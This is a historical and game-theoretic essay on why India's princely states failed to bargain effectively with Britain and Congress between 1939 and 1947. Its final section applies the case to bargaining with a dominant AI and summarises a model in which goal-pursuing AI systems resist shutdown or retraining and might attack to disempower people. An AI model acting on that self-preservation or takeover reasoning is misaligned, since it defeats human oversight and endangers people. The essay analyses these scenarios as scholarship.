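These explanations do not establish whether refusal was a mistake for the rulers. Ashton judges it mostly from the British side, as a failure by "Imperial allies", and Narendra Singh writes that the princes "failed to capitalise" on the offer. A ruler who read the terms in 1939 had to decide whether he would be safer signing or refusing.

A prince had good reasons to hold out in June 1939, and it was not foolish to think that this might work. He could join the federation later, but once in he could never leave, and if enough others also refused, there would be no federal ministry for Congress to control. The British privately shared his doubts about Britain's guarantees. An anonymous pamphlet of 1939, which Copland prints at the head of his chapter, gave thanks that someone had warned the princes in time of "the deadly abyss". The resolution at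 Bombay had left room for a better offer, and within about five weeks Linlithgow was asking London for one.

The same doubts about Britain could also be used to argue for signing. If the British could not keep their treaties, a ruler who stayed out would be as exposed as one who joined, and he would have no seat in the legislature and no Federal Court to appeal to. The weak guarantees therefore gave rulers good reason to demand better ones, but much less reason to rely on the treaties alone. A ruler could answer that joining would bring federal officials into his state and that a later Indian government might rewrite the constitution anyway.

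The choice depended largely on how long a ruler expected British power to last, and the British gave him little help in judging this. They kept their doubts about the treaties to themselves and knew more than they admitted about how weak the states had become. In August 1934 Ronald Wingate, a senior official in the Political Department, wrote that the federal plan relied on the states to balance British India, while thirty years of non-interference were destroying their ability to do so. His superior, Bertrand Glancy, told London that Wingate was suffering from overwork. When Linlithgow and Zetland reached a similar conclusion in 1939 and abandoned the policy, they did not announce the change publicly, partly because they feared that doing so would drive the princes towards Congress.

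Rejecting the terms in June 1939 was reasonable given what the rulers knew, but their assumption that they could safely wait for better ones was weaker. Linlithgow had warned sixteen of them that March that the old order had gone. A large state with its own police and revenue might have been able to take the risk of waiting for some years, but a small state surrounded by Congress provinces was already in trouble, and its seats in the federal legislature would have given it more influence than it had ever had.

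## The Chamber's last years, 1940 to 1947

For several years after Linlithgow suspended the federation, the rulers seemed to have lost little by refusing it. The Congress ministries in the provinces had resigned, and *Indian summer* (Copland, 1997) describes the war as a reprieve for the princes because it strengthened British control and halted constitutional change. In January 1940 the Standing Committee asked Linlithgow to make no commitment affecting the states without their consent, and he promised to honour the treaties in full. But by the time serious negotiations resumed in 1946, the British were preparing to leave India.

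### The Chamber in wartime

In March 1942, with Japanese troops in Burma, the British cabinet sent one of its members, Sir Stafford Cripps, to offer India a constitution-making body after the war. The new Indian Union would be a Dominion free to leave the Commonwealth. Provinces that disliked its constitution could frame their own, and each princely state could join or stay out.

The Jam Sahib of Nawanagar, successor to the ruler who had opposed federation in 1932, was now Chancellor. He met Cripps on 2 April with the rulers of Bikaner and Patiala, and the Nizam sent his own representative, the Nawab of Chhatari. According to Menon, they asked whether states that stayed out could form a sovereign union of their own. Cripps saw no fundamental difficulty but could not commit the government. He was clearer about paramountcy, saying that the Crown's obligations to a state would end if it joined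 the Union, but that Britain would continue to protect the states that stayed out, by force in the last resort.

A cautious ruler could therefore have refused to join and kept British protection. The offer lapsed when Congress and the Muslim League rejected it on 10 April. The chief minister of one large state wrote to the Political Department, "Personally I feel that we escaped one very narrowly." Menon thinks the episode nevertheless convinced the rulers that Britain would almost certainly let them down if their interests conflicted with those of British India. When the Chancellor asked for reassurance, the department replied in January 1943 that Britain would fulfil its fundamental obligations, but that the meaning of the treaties must increasingly depend on how the states adapted to changing times. It also discouraged a separate union of states, which Menon had advised Linlithgow against.

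The Chamber became better organised during these years. Its Standing Committee grew from seven members in 1921 to at least twenty-one by the end of 1944. Gwalior, whose previous ruler had left the committee in 1924, was again prominent in it. The large states that had stayed out in 1921 came closest to working with the Chamber after it set up a separate Negotiating Committee in 1946. Ministers from Mysore, Baroda and Travancore took part in that committee's meeting with the Viceroy in June 1947, although Baroda was by then acting independently.

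Hamidullah, the Nawab of Bhopal, who had been Chancellor in 1931, held the office again by September 1944. He wanted to make the princes a "Third Force" in Indian politics. Under his plan, India would have a weak central government and the states would keep every power they had not given up. If Congress and the League opposed each other at the centre, the states could hold the balance of power.

### The resignations of December 1944

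On 18 September 1944 Bhopal gave notice of a resolution for the Chamber's December session. It declared that the Crown could not transfer its relationship with the states to anyone else without their consent, and complained that the British had recently been altering that relationship "by unilateral action". The complaint may have referred to a 1943 scheme that attached many tiny territories in Kathiawar and Gujarat, with about 800,000 people, to neighbouring states.

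Lord Wavell, who had succeeded Linlithgow as Viceroy, presided over the Chamber and could control its business. On 26 November he disallowed the resolution, saying that the princes should not air such a delicate subject in public while discussing it with him. On 2 December he replied formally to points a deputation of princes had raised in September. The next day the Chancellor, the Pro-Chancellor and nineteen other members of the Standing Committee resigned, according to Hansard's *Indian States Chamber of Princes* (1944).

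There is some doubt about which issue finally caused the resignations. Menon attributes them to both the banned resolution and the unsatisfactory replies, and quotes the committee's protest at the "gradual deterioration of the position of the States". A news agency report, *Princes’ Rights* (Papers Past), said that the princes had demanded a guarantee that their relationship with the Crown would survive a transfer of power to an Indian government, and that Wavell was understood to have refused it. Leopold Amery, the Secretary of State, told the Commons that the princes had not named a particular issue and that the reply contained nothing new in principle or policy. His statement does not contradict the report, since refusing such a guarantee would have been consistent with earlier policy.

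The protest had wide support. On 4 December eighty rulers met informally in Delhi under the Maharaja of Gwalior and endorsed it, and Wavell had to postpone the session. But the princes who had resigned promised him that they would continue to help in the war, which was what the British most needed from them. The protest could therefore embarrass the government without depriving it of troops or money.

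The dispute lasted more than six months. On 25 June 1945 Wavell assured the princes that the Crown would not transfer its relationship with them without their consent, provided that they did not unreasonably withhold consent to changes that emerged from negotiations. Bhopal accepted the condition but added that the changes must be ones "which we consider reasonable", and the committee's members withdrew their resignations.

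Wavell's assurance gave the princes less than it appeared to. In 1929 the Indian States Committee had already advised against transferring paramountcy without the princes' consent. Wavell added a condition to this, and he did not promise that Britain would keep exercising paramountcy. Within a year the British found that they could end paramountcy without transferring it to anyone.

### What the Cabinet Mission told the princes

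A Labour government took office in Britain in July 1945 and decided to settle the terms of Indian self-government quickly. The following March it sent three cabinet ministers to India: Lord Pethick-Lawrence, the Secretary of State; Cripps; and A.V. Alexander. Shortly before they arrived, the Prime Minister, Clement Attlee, said of the states that there could be "no positive veto on advance". Pethick-Lawrence told journalists that he was inviting the states to take part but that they were not obliged to accept, and compared the offer to a dinner invitation.

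The Cabinet Mission heard the Chancellor, the middle-sized states and the smaller states in turn, and gave Hyderabad, Travancore and Jaipur interviews of their own. They all opposed transferring paramountcy to an Indian government but agreed on little else:

- Bhopal wanted a loose federation, and suggested that if India was to be divided in two, the states might form a third country.
- The Maharaja of Dungarpur, for the smaller states, wanted to combine all the states except Hyderabad, Kashmir and Mysore into nine regional groups, with guarantees that the larger states would not absorb the others.
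- The Raja of Bilaspur, who also spoke for the smaller states, opposed grouping and was ready to fight for the independence of his own state, which had little more than 100,000 people.
- Chhatari, for Hyderabad, asked for the return of territory it had ceded to the East India Company, and said that it would remain independent if India was partitioned.

On 2 April Pethick-Lawrence told members of the Standing Committee that paramountcy would end if British India became independent. Britain would keep no troops in India to maintain internal order and could not meet its treaty obligations, so the states would be free of theirs. He did not intend to stress this to the politicians of British India, because it might weaken the states' position in negotiations.

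The Mission set out the policy in a memorandum that it gave Bhopal on 12 May 1946. Once British India was fully self-governing, the Crown would stop exercising paramountcy, and all the rights that the states had surrendered to it would return to them. The states would then have to federate with the new government or governments, or make "particular political arrangements" with them. The policy would free the rulers from the Political Department, as the Chamber's leaders had wanted since 1918, but it would also remove the Crown's protection, on which the Nizam and the Maharaja of Rewa had relied in 1932.

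Four days later the Mission published its plan for India as a whole. A Union government would control only foreign affairs, defence and communications, and the states would keep all other powers. The states would have up to 93 seats in the Constituent Assembly that would write the constitution. A negotiating committee would represent them until they took these seats. *The debates over India’s constitutional future* (2026) argues that the Mission essentially sidestepped the problem of the states, because it did not want to commit the princes in advance to specific conditions for entering the Assembly.

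Bhopal tried to get the British to set such conditions before they left. He wanted an assurance that the Union could not decide any major question specifically affecting the states unless a majority of their representatives agreed, and that the states could call for a review of the constitution every ten years. Wavell answered that the states would have to negotiate most of these points with the British Indian members of the Assembly. Bhopal wrote back that the British should not leave the states as "a sort of no man's child".

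Sir Conrad Corfield, head of the Political Department, was more encouraging. In June he told the Chamber's committees in Bombay that the end of paramountcy gave the states the best possible bargaining position. He advised them to set up a Negotiating Committee with detailed instructions, and on 10 June the Standing Committee did so. Corfield was right that the states would no longer owe anything to a paramount power, but this was worth much less to a state that could not defend itself or survive a dispute with its neighbours.

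### The split over the Constituent Assembly

The Assembly first met on 9 December 1946 without the Muslim League, which was boycotting it. On 21 December it appointed a committee to negotiate with the princes. Jawaharlal Nehru, who led the interim government, said openly that he regretted having to meet a committee of rulers that included no representatives of their subjects.

The Chamber's Standing Committee prepared its terms, and on 29 January 1947 a conference of rulers in Bombay resolved that the states would join the Union only by negotiation, that discussions would not commit them, and that each state would make its final decision after seeing the whole constitution. The Union was not to interfere with a state's dynasty, boundaries or internal constitution. The resolution named the Negotiating Committee as the only body competent to conduct the preliminary negotiations for the states.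 The committee's exclusive role was hard to reconcile with each ruler's right to decide for himself, and some rulers had already begun to act separately.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 30 July 1946 | Cochin announces that it will take part in the Assembly and send members elected by its legislative council |
| 8 February 1947 | Baroda announces that it is negotiating with the Assembly directly and that the January resolution does not bind it |
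| 1 April 1947 | Bikaner walks out of the Standing Committee |
| Later in April 1947 | Patiala, the Pro-Chancellor, decides to send representatives |
| 28 April 1947 | The first states take their seats |

The two negotiating committees met on 8 February. Nehru and Vallabhbhai Patel wanted to discuss only how the states would enter the Assembly, but Bhopal insisted on first getting satisfactory assurances about the January terms. The next day the talks nearly broke down before the Maharaja of Patiala intervened. Nehru then said that Congress did not wish to obstruct monarchy in the states, would not change their boundaries without consent, and would not compel any state to join. By 2 March the committees had agreed on the distribution of seats and that the states would elect half their representatives. Congress had previously insisted that only elected representatives could speak for the states,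 so the Negotiating Committee had won a concession by bargaining for the states together.

Between these meetings, on 20 February, Attlee announced that Britain would transfer power by June 1948. Bhopal still wanted the states to wait. Before the rulers' conference in April, Sadul Singh, who had succeeded his father Ganga Singh as Maharaja of Bikaner, circulated a statement opposing what he called a policy of "wait-and-see". He gave several reasons:

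- The states needed a strong central government in place when the British left, because their territories were interspersed with those of British India.
- If they stayed out, people would think they were helping the Muslim League.
- Their subjects wanted them to join, and a ruler who refused would lose his people's support.
- A state that stayed out and made agreements with the centre later would be in much the same position towards it as before.

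The conference of 2 April tried to avoid an open break by declaring that states wishing to enter the Assembly could do so "at the appropriate stage", after the Assembly had ratified the agreement between the two committees. Nehru replied that his committee needed only to report the agreement. Bhopal therefore advised the states to stay out, and suggested to Patiala that rulers holding office in the Chamber should carry out its recommendations whatever their personal views. Patiala answered that his office imposed no special obligation on his government and that delay would harm both his state and the country. The Chamber's rules gave Bhopal no way to compel him.

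Congress was also pressing the rulers. On 18 April Nehru declared that the country would treat any state that stayed out of the Assembly as hostile. Liaquat Ali Khan of the Muslim League told the states to ignore the "idle threat". Patiala and Bikaner had taken their position before Nehru spoke, but his warning gave undecided rulers another reason to follow them. It is therefore hard to tell how freely the states that joined on 28 April had chosen.

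Menon names seven states that took their seats on 28 April: Baroda, Bikaner, Cochin, Jaipur, Jodhpur, Patiala and Rewa. The official record of the Constituent Assembly of India (1947) adds Udaipur. *Princes Finally Join the Constituent Assembly, Even as Partition Looms* (Basu, 2025) gives the number as sixteen, but this may count representatives, since Baroda, Jaipur and Jodhpur each sent two. Sir Brojendra Lal Mitter, the chief minister of Baroda, told the Assembly that the states would share India's freedom and so wanted to share responsibility for its constitution. K.M. Panikkar, who had helped prepare the Chamber's case in 1928 and was now Bikaner's minister, spoke after him. Basu quotes Panikkar's later remark that what mattered was "the importance of the states we represented".

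### The end of the Chamber

On 3 June Lord Mountbatten, Viceroy since March, announced that Britain would transfer power to two Dominions, India and Pakistan. That evening he told the states' Negotiating Committee that neither was likely to have the loose central government that the Cabinet Mission had planned. Partition destroyed the basis of Bhopal's strategy, because the states could no longer hold the balance between Congress and the League within a single Union.

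The Nawab of Bhopal resigned as Chancellor and withdrew his state from the Chamber and all its subordinate bodies. In his resignation letter he wrote that Bhopal would become independent when paramountcy ended, and that the Chamber belonged to a constitutional system that would then have no further function. He would negotiate directly with both new governments.

Patiala succeeded him, but Menon describes the organisation as in chaos. The Standing Committee later resolved that the Chamber would cease to exist when paramountcy lapsed. Some rulers wanted a new body to replace it. The larger states, which had their own seats in the Assembly, drew up a constitution for one, while the smaller states grew anxious about their intentions. The rulers ran out of time to settle the matter. On 25 July Mountbatten told a special session of the Chamber that states should accede before 15 August. He then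 named ten rulers and twelve ministers to discuss the details.

Most of the states acceded to India for defence, external affairs and communications, while others, including Junagadh, acceded to Pakistan. When paramountcy lapsed on 15 August, Kashmir had put off its decision and Hyderabad had not reached a settlement, according to the official documents in *Constitutional Relations Between Britain and India*.

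### The divisions of 1931 and 1932 again

The 1947 split resembled the failure of the Jam Sahib's threatened boycott in August 1932. Bhopal, who had helped undermine that threat, now tried to hold the princes back, and Bikaner and Patiala disowned him. On both occasions the Chancellor's threat depended on rulers who regarded the Chamber's decisions as advice.

The idea of a separate bloc of states also returned, with different supporters. In 1931 Patiala had sponsored the confederation scheme against Bikaner and Bhopal. By 1946 Bhopal was suggesting a third India made up of the states, and the new Maharaja of Patiala soon became one of Bhopal's main opponents. Bikaner favoured joining British India both times. The smaller states still feared the larger ones, and Hyderabad still preferred to negotiate for itself. Both divisions had outlasted changes of ruler and Viceroy, so the quarrel between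 Bhopal and Bikaner cannot fully explain the Chamber's collapse.

Religion mattered more in 1947. Partition put Muslim rulers of mainly Hindu states, such as Bhopal and Hyderabad, in a particularly difficult position. Menon reports that communal violence in northern India turned non-Muslim rulers away from Pakistan. From July 1947 Menon was the senior official in the department that persuaded the states to accede to India, so his account is more reliable on the sequence of events than on the Nawab of Bhopal's motives.

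The greatest change was in the consequences for a ruler who refused to join. In the 1930s the British could not start the federation without the princes, but in 1947 the Assembly was already at work and needed no minimum number of states. A ruler who refused in 1939 kept his treaties and the British troops who backed them, even if he doubted their value. One who refused in 1947 would have neither after 15 August, and his neighbours would already have helped to write the constitution of the country around him.

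## A bargaining analysis of the princes' failure

In June 1939 the rulers could stop the federation, but they could not get the schedule of treaty rights they wanted from it. A group can block a settlement if enough of its members refuse, even for different reasons. To get better terms, the members must first agree on what they want. The other side must then prefer conceding to having no settlement, and must expect the concession to persuade enough members to join.

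The 1935 Act gave the rulers ample power to block the federation, since eight of them could have stopped it on population alone. They had much less power over the terms because the Crown could also refuse a state's entry. In February 1935, according to the press report *Indian Princes*, the government planned to invite states to accept the first forty-five items on the federal list, but insisted on being able to turn away a state whose conditions made its entry of little or no value. The British could also do without a federation, at least for a time, because provincial self-government went ahead in 1937 without the princes.

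### Three states and one demand

The economist Mancur Olson pointed out in 1965 that when a group seeks a benefit all its members will share, each is tempted to leave the effort to others, since he will benefit whether or not he helps. A limit on paramountcy would have been such a benefit for the princes. Officials had long applied principles from one state to others, and they would have found it awkward to let one ruler appeal to a court and refuse his neighbour the same right. But the British could make financial concessions to a single state, such as remitting Mysore's tribute, without giving anything to Bikaner.

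This distinction fits what the princes obtained. The British made their main financial concessions after talking to the states separately. They never conceded the binding tribunals for disputes with the Crown that the Chamber's leaders had requested since 1918.

Olson's problem arises even when everyone wants the same thing, and the princes did not. At Simla in 1932 Bikaner and Bhopal asked for tribunals that could overrule the Crown, while Hyderabad and Rewa wanted the Crown to stay free to protect them. A small example shows why this was hard to settle. Take three states:

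- a large landlocked state, which trades through its neighbours' ports and wants British help against them
- a middling state, whose ruler mainly wants to keep British officials out of his affairs
- a small state, which relies on those officials to restrain larger states and cannot afford long lawsuits

The numbers below are invented. They show how much better or worse off each state would be if all three together obtained what they demanded, compared with making no joint demand. They include the harm from a quarrel with the Political Department.

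| Joint demand | Large state | Middling state | Small state | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A court that can overrule the Crown | −3 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| No court, but a firmer promise of British protection | 4 | −3 | 2 | 3 |
| A court that can only advise | −1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |

Every demand leaves at least one state worse off, so no demand has the support of all three. The advisory court, which resembles the formula that Bikaner and Bhopal had to accept at Simla, gives the middling state less than half of what it wanted and gives the others too little to justify the effort. Yet the three states could easily unite against a British offer that made each of them worse off, without agreeing on what was wrong with it.

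The states could solve the problem by compensating each other. Suppose they chose the promise of protection, and the large state paid the middling one 3 units while the small state paid it 1. Each would then be 1 unit better off than if they had made no demand. Che and Spier (2008), in *Exploiting Plaintiffs Through Settlement*, found that such payments help plaintiffs suing the same defendant jointly get more from him.

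The princes had few ways to compensate each other for concessions. They had no common treasury, and many saw their rights as a matter of honour that money could not replace. Seats in the federal legislature were the most obvious thing to trade, since Hyderabad could have given up a few to win support for its own demands. But the princes could not agree on how to divide the seats, which became another source of conflict.

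By 1939 the princes had found a better way to handle their disagreements in the schedule of treaty rights that Hydari's committee requested. Nawanagar could list its customs rights and Hyderabad its military guarantees. Rulers with different aims could all support this demand, which is probably why it united them after they had failed to unite over paramountcy. Disagreement among the princes therefore explains their weakness in 1932 much better than it explains why they got nothing in 1939.

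### Separate offers

The British dealt with each ruler individually, and economists have studied how a stronger party can gain from doing this. In *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule*, Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier (2003) modelled a dictator who taxes two groups of producers for his own benefit. The groups can remove him only if both agree. If one group proposes removing him, he can make the other a new offer before it answers. If he can afford an offer that the second group prefers to democracy, the challenge fails. Both groups foresee this, so neither challenges him and he never has to pay the bribe.

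The strategy works because the dictator can respond after a challenge and treat the groups differently. The British could do both, since every Instrument was a separate document that needed the Crown's approval. The clearest example came in Mysore in 1936, when Jeremy Raisman, the finance official travelling with Lothian, suggested exchanging tribute for other revenue and privileges.

The offer did not separate Mysore from the other states. Its chief minister accepted the arrangement in 1938 but joined the other ministers in objecting that the terms did not protect treaty rights. Acemoglu and his co-authors also found that a dictator has more trouble when one group is much more productive than the other, because that group gains more from removing him and is harder to buy off. Hyderabad was similarly hard to satisfy, though it mostly wanted autonomy and protection.

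*Divide and Conquer* (Posner, Spier and Vermeule, 2009) examines cases where an outsider would lose if others co-operated. Part of the analysis uses the stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone. Hunting the stag is best for everyone but risky for anyone who doubts the others. The outsider can sabotage communication between the players, bribe some of them or penalise those who co-operate.

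Linlithgow could use few of these methods apart from bribery. He replaced a conference with separate visits in 1936, but the rulers still met in Bombay. The government had promised Parliament not to put pressure on them, which ruled out most penalties. He could still offer concessions with London's permission, which he repeatedly requested.

Applying these theories to the princes raises a more serious difficulty. In Che and Spier's model, the defendant makes each plaintiff a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and the plaintiffs settle for less than their claims are jointly worth. The rulers also received such offers in 1939, but refused them. A plaintiff who refuses has to pay for a trial, whereas a ruler who refused kept his existing position with little immediate loss. The accession threshold also protected the rulers from being won over one at a time, because the British gained nothing from a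 few accessions. Separate offers thus help to explain why the princes won so little on paramountcy, but not why they refused to join.

The British did not always benefit from a divided Chamber either. The Chamber walkouts of 1933, for example, left Hoare without a body that could promise the princes' accession. In a working paper described on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, Brenton Kenkel disputes the common belief that a conqueror who demands tribute always gains by dividing his subjects.

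Divisions among the princes probably helped the British more during the long growth of paramountcy. In *First They Came for the Others*, Che, Huang and Lim (2026) ask why a bystander might not help the first victim of an attack, even though the two could resist successfully together. The bystander has to judge whether the attacker is after only the first victim or will attack her next. She stays out if she expects to lose less by waiting than by joining the fight.

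Suppose, using invented numbers, that the second victim would lose 10 if conquered and 2 by fighting, and that the attacker has a 30% chance of beating the two victims if they fight together. She then loses 5 on average by joining the fight, so she joins only if she thinks she has more than a 50% chance of being attacked next. If the first victim expects her to stay out, he surrenders, because fighting alone would be worse.

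This fits Lee-Warner's method well, since other rulers could regard a new principle as one state's private matter until officials applied it to them. Che and his co-authors add a paradox that fits the princes too. If an attacker loses something by attacking, a bystander is more likely to assume that the attacker had some special reason for this attack. After 1909 the British rarely intervened in the states, so a ruler could more easily believe that a prince who lost his powers had brought it on himself. The policy reassured the princes, but it may also have given them less reason to defend each other.

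Regular meetings would not necessarily have solved this problem. *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2012) analyzes leaders who take from some people and share the proceeds with others to buy their support. It shows in theory that repeated dealings among the people affected may deter such a leader only to a limited extent. The Chamber gave its members nearly two decades of practice, but it could not make any of them share the burden of another ruler's dispute.

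### Waiting for a better offer

A ruler who disliked the terms also had to consider whether the British would improve them. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon asked why states fight when a settlement would spare both sides the losses of war. Part of his answer was that each side knows more about its own strength and resolve than the other does, and has reason to exaggerate them. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) describes how, under such uncertainty, one side can make increasingly generous offers, hoping to concede no more than it must. The opponents who are easiest to satisfy settle early, and the rest hold out.

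The princes had good reason to expect a series of improved offers. The British kept improving the financial terms until 1938, and then called the offer final. In August 1937 Linlithgow had warned that if the government postponed concessions, the princes, "having seen the first scheme successfully rejected", would demand much more. Ashton cites this as one of Linlithgow's arguments for conceding quickly, but it also shows what a ruler could hope to gain by refusing.

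The government tried to discourage this hope in public. A week after the Bombay vote, an MP asked whether it was reconsidering the whole question of federation, and the minister told him not to draw that conclusion, according to Hansard. But within a month Linlithgow was asking London for a new concession, which Zetland refused. Though the rulers could not see this correspondence, it shows that they had guessed right about Linlithgow and wrong about Zetland.

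Waiting made sense only if a ruler expected his position not to weaken in the meantime. Each ruler's choice also depended on what the others did, because the federation could not begin until enough of them had joined.

### How the threshold made beliefs matter

Suppose there are ten equal states, and a federation begins if at least six join. The payoffs to each ruler are again invented.

| The ruler's choice | If the federation begins | If it does not begin |
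|---|---|---|
| He signs | 2 | −1 |
| He stays out | −2 | 0 |

A ruler loses 2 if he stays out of a working federation, because the central government makes decisions without him. He loses 1 if he signs for a federation that never begins, because he has revealed how little he would accept and annoyed his neighbours.

If all ten rulers sign, none of them gains by withdrawing. The federation would still begin with the other nine, and the ruler who withdrew would get −2 instead of 2. It is also stable for all ten to stay out, because a ruler who signed alone would get −1 instead of 0. The same rulers with the same interests can therefore end up with either result, depending on what they expect each other to do.

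Let *q* be the probability a ruler assigns to at least six others signing. If we ignore the chance that his own signature will be decisive, signing gives him 2*q* − (1 − *q*) on average, and staying out gives him −2*q*. Signing is therefore better if *q* is more than one in five. The chance of being decisive would make signing slightly more attractive, because a ruler whose signature starts the federation gets 2 instead of 0.

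On these assumptions, the India Office's expectation that rulers would join of their own accord makes sense. It believed that rulers who stayed out would suffer, so even a modest belief that others were joining should have been enough to persuade a ruler to join. Lothian's wish to move quickly in 1935 also makes sense, because he thought all the princes regarded federation as inevitable at that time. In the example, this corresponds to a value of *q* close to one.

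But the Act made staying out more attractive than London supposed. A ruler could wait to see how the federation treated its members before joining, but once he joined he could never leave. Suppose that this freedom to wait makes staying out of a working federation worth 1 instead of −2. The ruler now signs only if he thinks there is more than an even chance that six others will. If staying out is worth 3, universal membership is no longer stable, because each ruler would rather let others take the risk. Membership of exactly six would still be stable, since any of the six who withdrew would stop the federation and get 0, but all ten rulers would prefer to be among the four outside.

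London's procedure gave the rulers little help in forming these beliefs. The India Office put off asking them to commit themselves until the last stage, so they could hardly reassure one another by accepting early. The emissaries then saw the rulers separately, so a prince inclined to join did not have to say so in front of the others. Linlithgow may have been right that a conference would spread alarm, but by avoiding one he also gave up the chance for willing rulers to encourage doubtful ones.

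A different kind of offer might have moved the rulers from one stable result to the other. *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts* (Chan 2025) studies how a proposer can make offers to a group when several outcomes are possible. The proposer ranks the members and designs the offers so that the first has reason to accept whatever the others do, the second can then rely on the first accepting, and so on.

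In the ten-state example, the British could promise five rulers slightly more than 1 unit each if they signed and the federation failed to begin. Signing would then be safe for all five. A sixth ruler would know that his signature was enough to start the federation, and the other four would not want to be left outside. The federation would therefore begin, and the British would never have to pay. Linlithgow's plan of July 1939 was similar in part, because he hoped Baroda and Kashmir would set an example. But he proposed to guarantee their customs inside the federation, which would not have compensated them if the federation failed to begin.

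The example also shows that learning that other states intend to join will not persuade a ruler who prefers to stay out whatever they do. Patiala and the Nizam may well have held this preference by 1936. Rulers who disliked the scheme less probably gave more weight to what they expected other states to do.

### Promises about the future

Even rulers who wanted a federation had to ask whether anyone would keep its terms. Powell explains why a bargain should normally be available to states that might otherwise fight. Suppose one state has a 40 per cent chance of winning a war that would destroy a tenth of the disputed territory's value. If the whole territory is worth 1, war is worth 0.36 to this state and 0.54 to its opponent. If the opponent instead hands over territory worth 0.36 at the start, it keeps 0.64, and neither side is worse off than if it had fought.

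Such a bargain can still fail if one side cannot commit to keeping it. This commitment problem is the other main part of Fearon's answer, and Powell argues that it matters most when power shifts quickly and by a large amount. A side that expects to become much stronger can promise moderation now but will have little reason to keep its promise later. Powell includes cases where the bargain itself shifts power, because a concession makes the opponent stronger later.

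Accession would have been a concession of this kind, because a ruler would have permanently given up powers to a central government that Congress might one day control. Congress was not a party to the Instruments of Accession and had made no promise to respect them. Britain had made promises, but Zetland privately shared the princes' doubts about whether it could honour its treaties. Powell's argument about a side that grows too strong to be trusted applies to the princes' problem with Congress, but they also had to worry that Britain would become too weak to act as guarantor.

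The schedule of treaty rights would have solved only part of the princes' problem. A court could have ruled that the federation had broken a listed right, but someone would still have had to enforce the ruling. The princes' demand for a schedule was reasonable because it would have made a breach harder to deny. But a schedule could not have kept the British in India, and once they decided to leave, even their promise not to transfer paramountcy gave the rulers little protection.

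The princes had a commitment problem of their own. The Bombay resolution left room for a better offer but did not promise that any ruler would join if the terms improved. The conference could not have made that promise for individual rulers anyway. In July Linlithgow could not assure Zetland that his new concession would bring in enough states, which gave Zetland another reason to refuse it. Because each ruler insisted on remaining free to decide, the British had less to gain from meeting a joint demand. This freedom did not weaken a joint refusal in the same way, because the British already knew what would happen if the rulers did nothing.

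In 1939 the princes had a common demand, but neither side could be confident of what it would receive in return. I think this uncertainty was the main reason the negotiations failed.

### Other readings of the failure

This analysis assumes that the rulers would have liked a joint bargain. The Nizam had objected to one on principle in 1921, and many others may have wanted only the best terms for themselves. The report that Baroda and Kashmir would join in return for a customs guarantee suggests that they did. Hydari's work on the common schedule is weaker evidence of a wish for joint terms than it looks, because the schedule would have had room for everything Hyderabad wanted. The instructions that ministers took to his committee would be better evidence. If a minister had orders to hold out for the schedule even if the British met his own state's demands, his ruler wanted more than a private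 deal.

The rulers may also have been weak because they were autocrats. A prince with strong support at home would have had less to fear from Congress, and could more safely have let his subjects elect members of the federal legislature. This complements the argument about promises, since such a ruler would have needed fewer guarantees. Mysore and Travancore faced agitation despite having legislative councils, but those councils had little power, so this does not show that real reform would have failed. The constitution that Aundh's ruler granted in 1939 came too late to have much bearing on the federal offer. A better test would compare neighbouring states of similar size with different institutions, to see whether the more representative ones faced less agitation and attached fewer limitations to their accession.

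Unity may also not have helped because the British were so much stronger. Che and his co-authors assume in their model that joint resistance is effective, but in India it may not have been. The events of early 1935 suggest that it sometimes was. While the princes were objecting to the bill, the government tabled amendments to the clause on the Instrument of Accession, and the Star (Christchurch) reported a belief that these would largely calm the princes' anxiety. The government needed the princes at that point because most Conservative MPs would not accept change at the centre without them.

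Those amendments did not limit paramountcy, so they do not prove that a united Chamber could have won its main demand. Cabinet papers from 1932 to 1935 could help settle this if they record what ministers were prepared to give up to keep the princes in. If ministers would have abandoned the federation rather than accept binding tribunals, unity would have given the princes a stronger veto but no gain on paramountcy. If ministers discussed accepting the tribunals, the princes lost a real opportunity by quarrelling in those years. By 1947 any such opportunity had gone, because the British were leaving whether or not the rulers agreed among themselves.

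## What the case suggests about human coalitions and a dominant AI system

Several recent writers on artificial intelligence (AI) ask how people could bargain with AI systems at least as powerful as themselves. Like the princes, people would have to work out what they could offer a stronger party and why it would keep its word. This comparison is an inference from the princes' history, and one case can support it only weakly.

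The stronger party might be an AI system that holds power, or the government or company that controls the strongest AI. Weaker countries bargaining with such a government would be closer to the princes' position, because they would be dealing with people who, like British ministers, had voters and rivals to consider. Suppose ten middling countries want access to the best AI system and a promise that they won't be cut off. Refusing to cooperate as a group would help them only if the controlling government needs something from them, such as computer chips or electricity. A country that supplies one of these could probably get good terms alone, so a coalition would have to offer it better ones. The Chamber never managed this with Hyderabad. The countries would also be safer with something they could keep if relations soured, such as their own copy of the system, than with a promise of continued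 access.

### Why people and AI systems might fight or trade

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) consider AI systems that can do most valuable work at least as well as people, can plan ahead, and pursue goals that people do not share. Under current law, such a system would be its owner's property. The owner would want to switch it off or retrain it, and the system could pursue its goals only by preventing this. The table gives their invented payoffs. An "attack" is an attempt to permanently disempower the other side.

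| | People attack | People leave AI systems alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems attack | 1,000 each | AI systems 5,000, people 0 |
| AI systems leave people alone | AI systems 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each get 1,000 instead of 3,000. A contract not to fight would not help, because if one side broke it and won, there would be no court left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue. The two sides could then make small trades that courts can enforce, such as a new vaccine in return for computing time. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, then after 1,667 trades each will have gained more than 5,000, which is more than either could get by attacking.

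This arithmetic works only if both sides expect the trading to last. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand after each trade that trading ends for good. Each side can then expect about 1,000 trades, worth 3,000 in total, and a successful attack is worth more. Salib and Goldstein leave such discounting out of their model and suggest that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed, but in this example no number of trades would be enough. They acknowledge that even when trade yields the most, each side has to trust the other not to attack first, as in the stag hunt.

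Salib and Goldstein also ask what people could sell to a system that did everything better than people do. Their example is an AI system whose goal is to find as many prime numbers as possible. If it were short of chips, it might pay people to maintain its servers so that it could use its computing time to find primes. If it were short of energy, which people also need, it would do better to seize the energy and let them "starve in the dark". Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI system with unlimited power would have no reason to co-operate with people.

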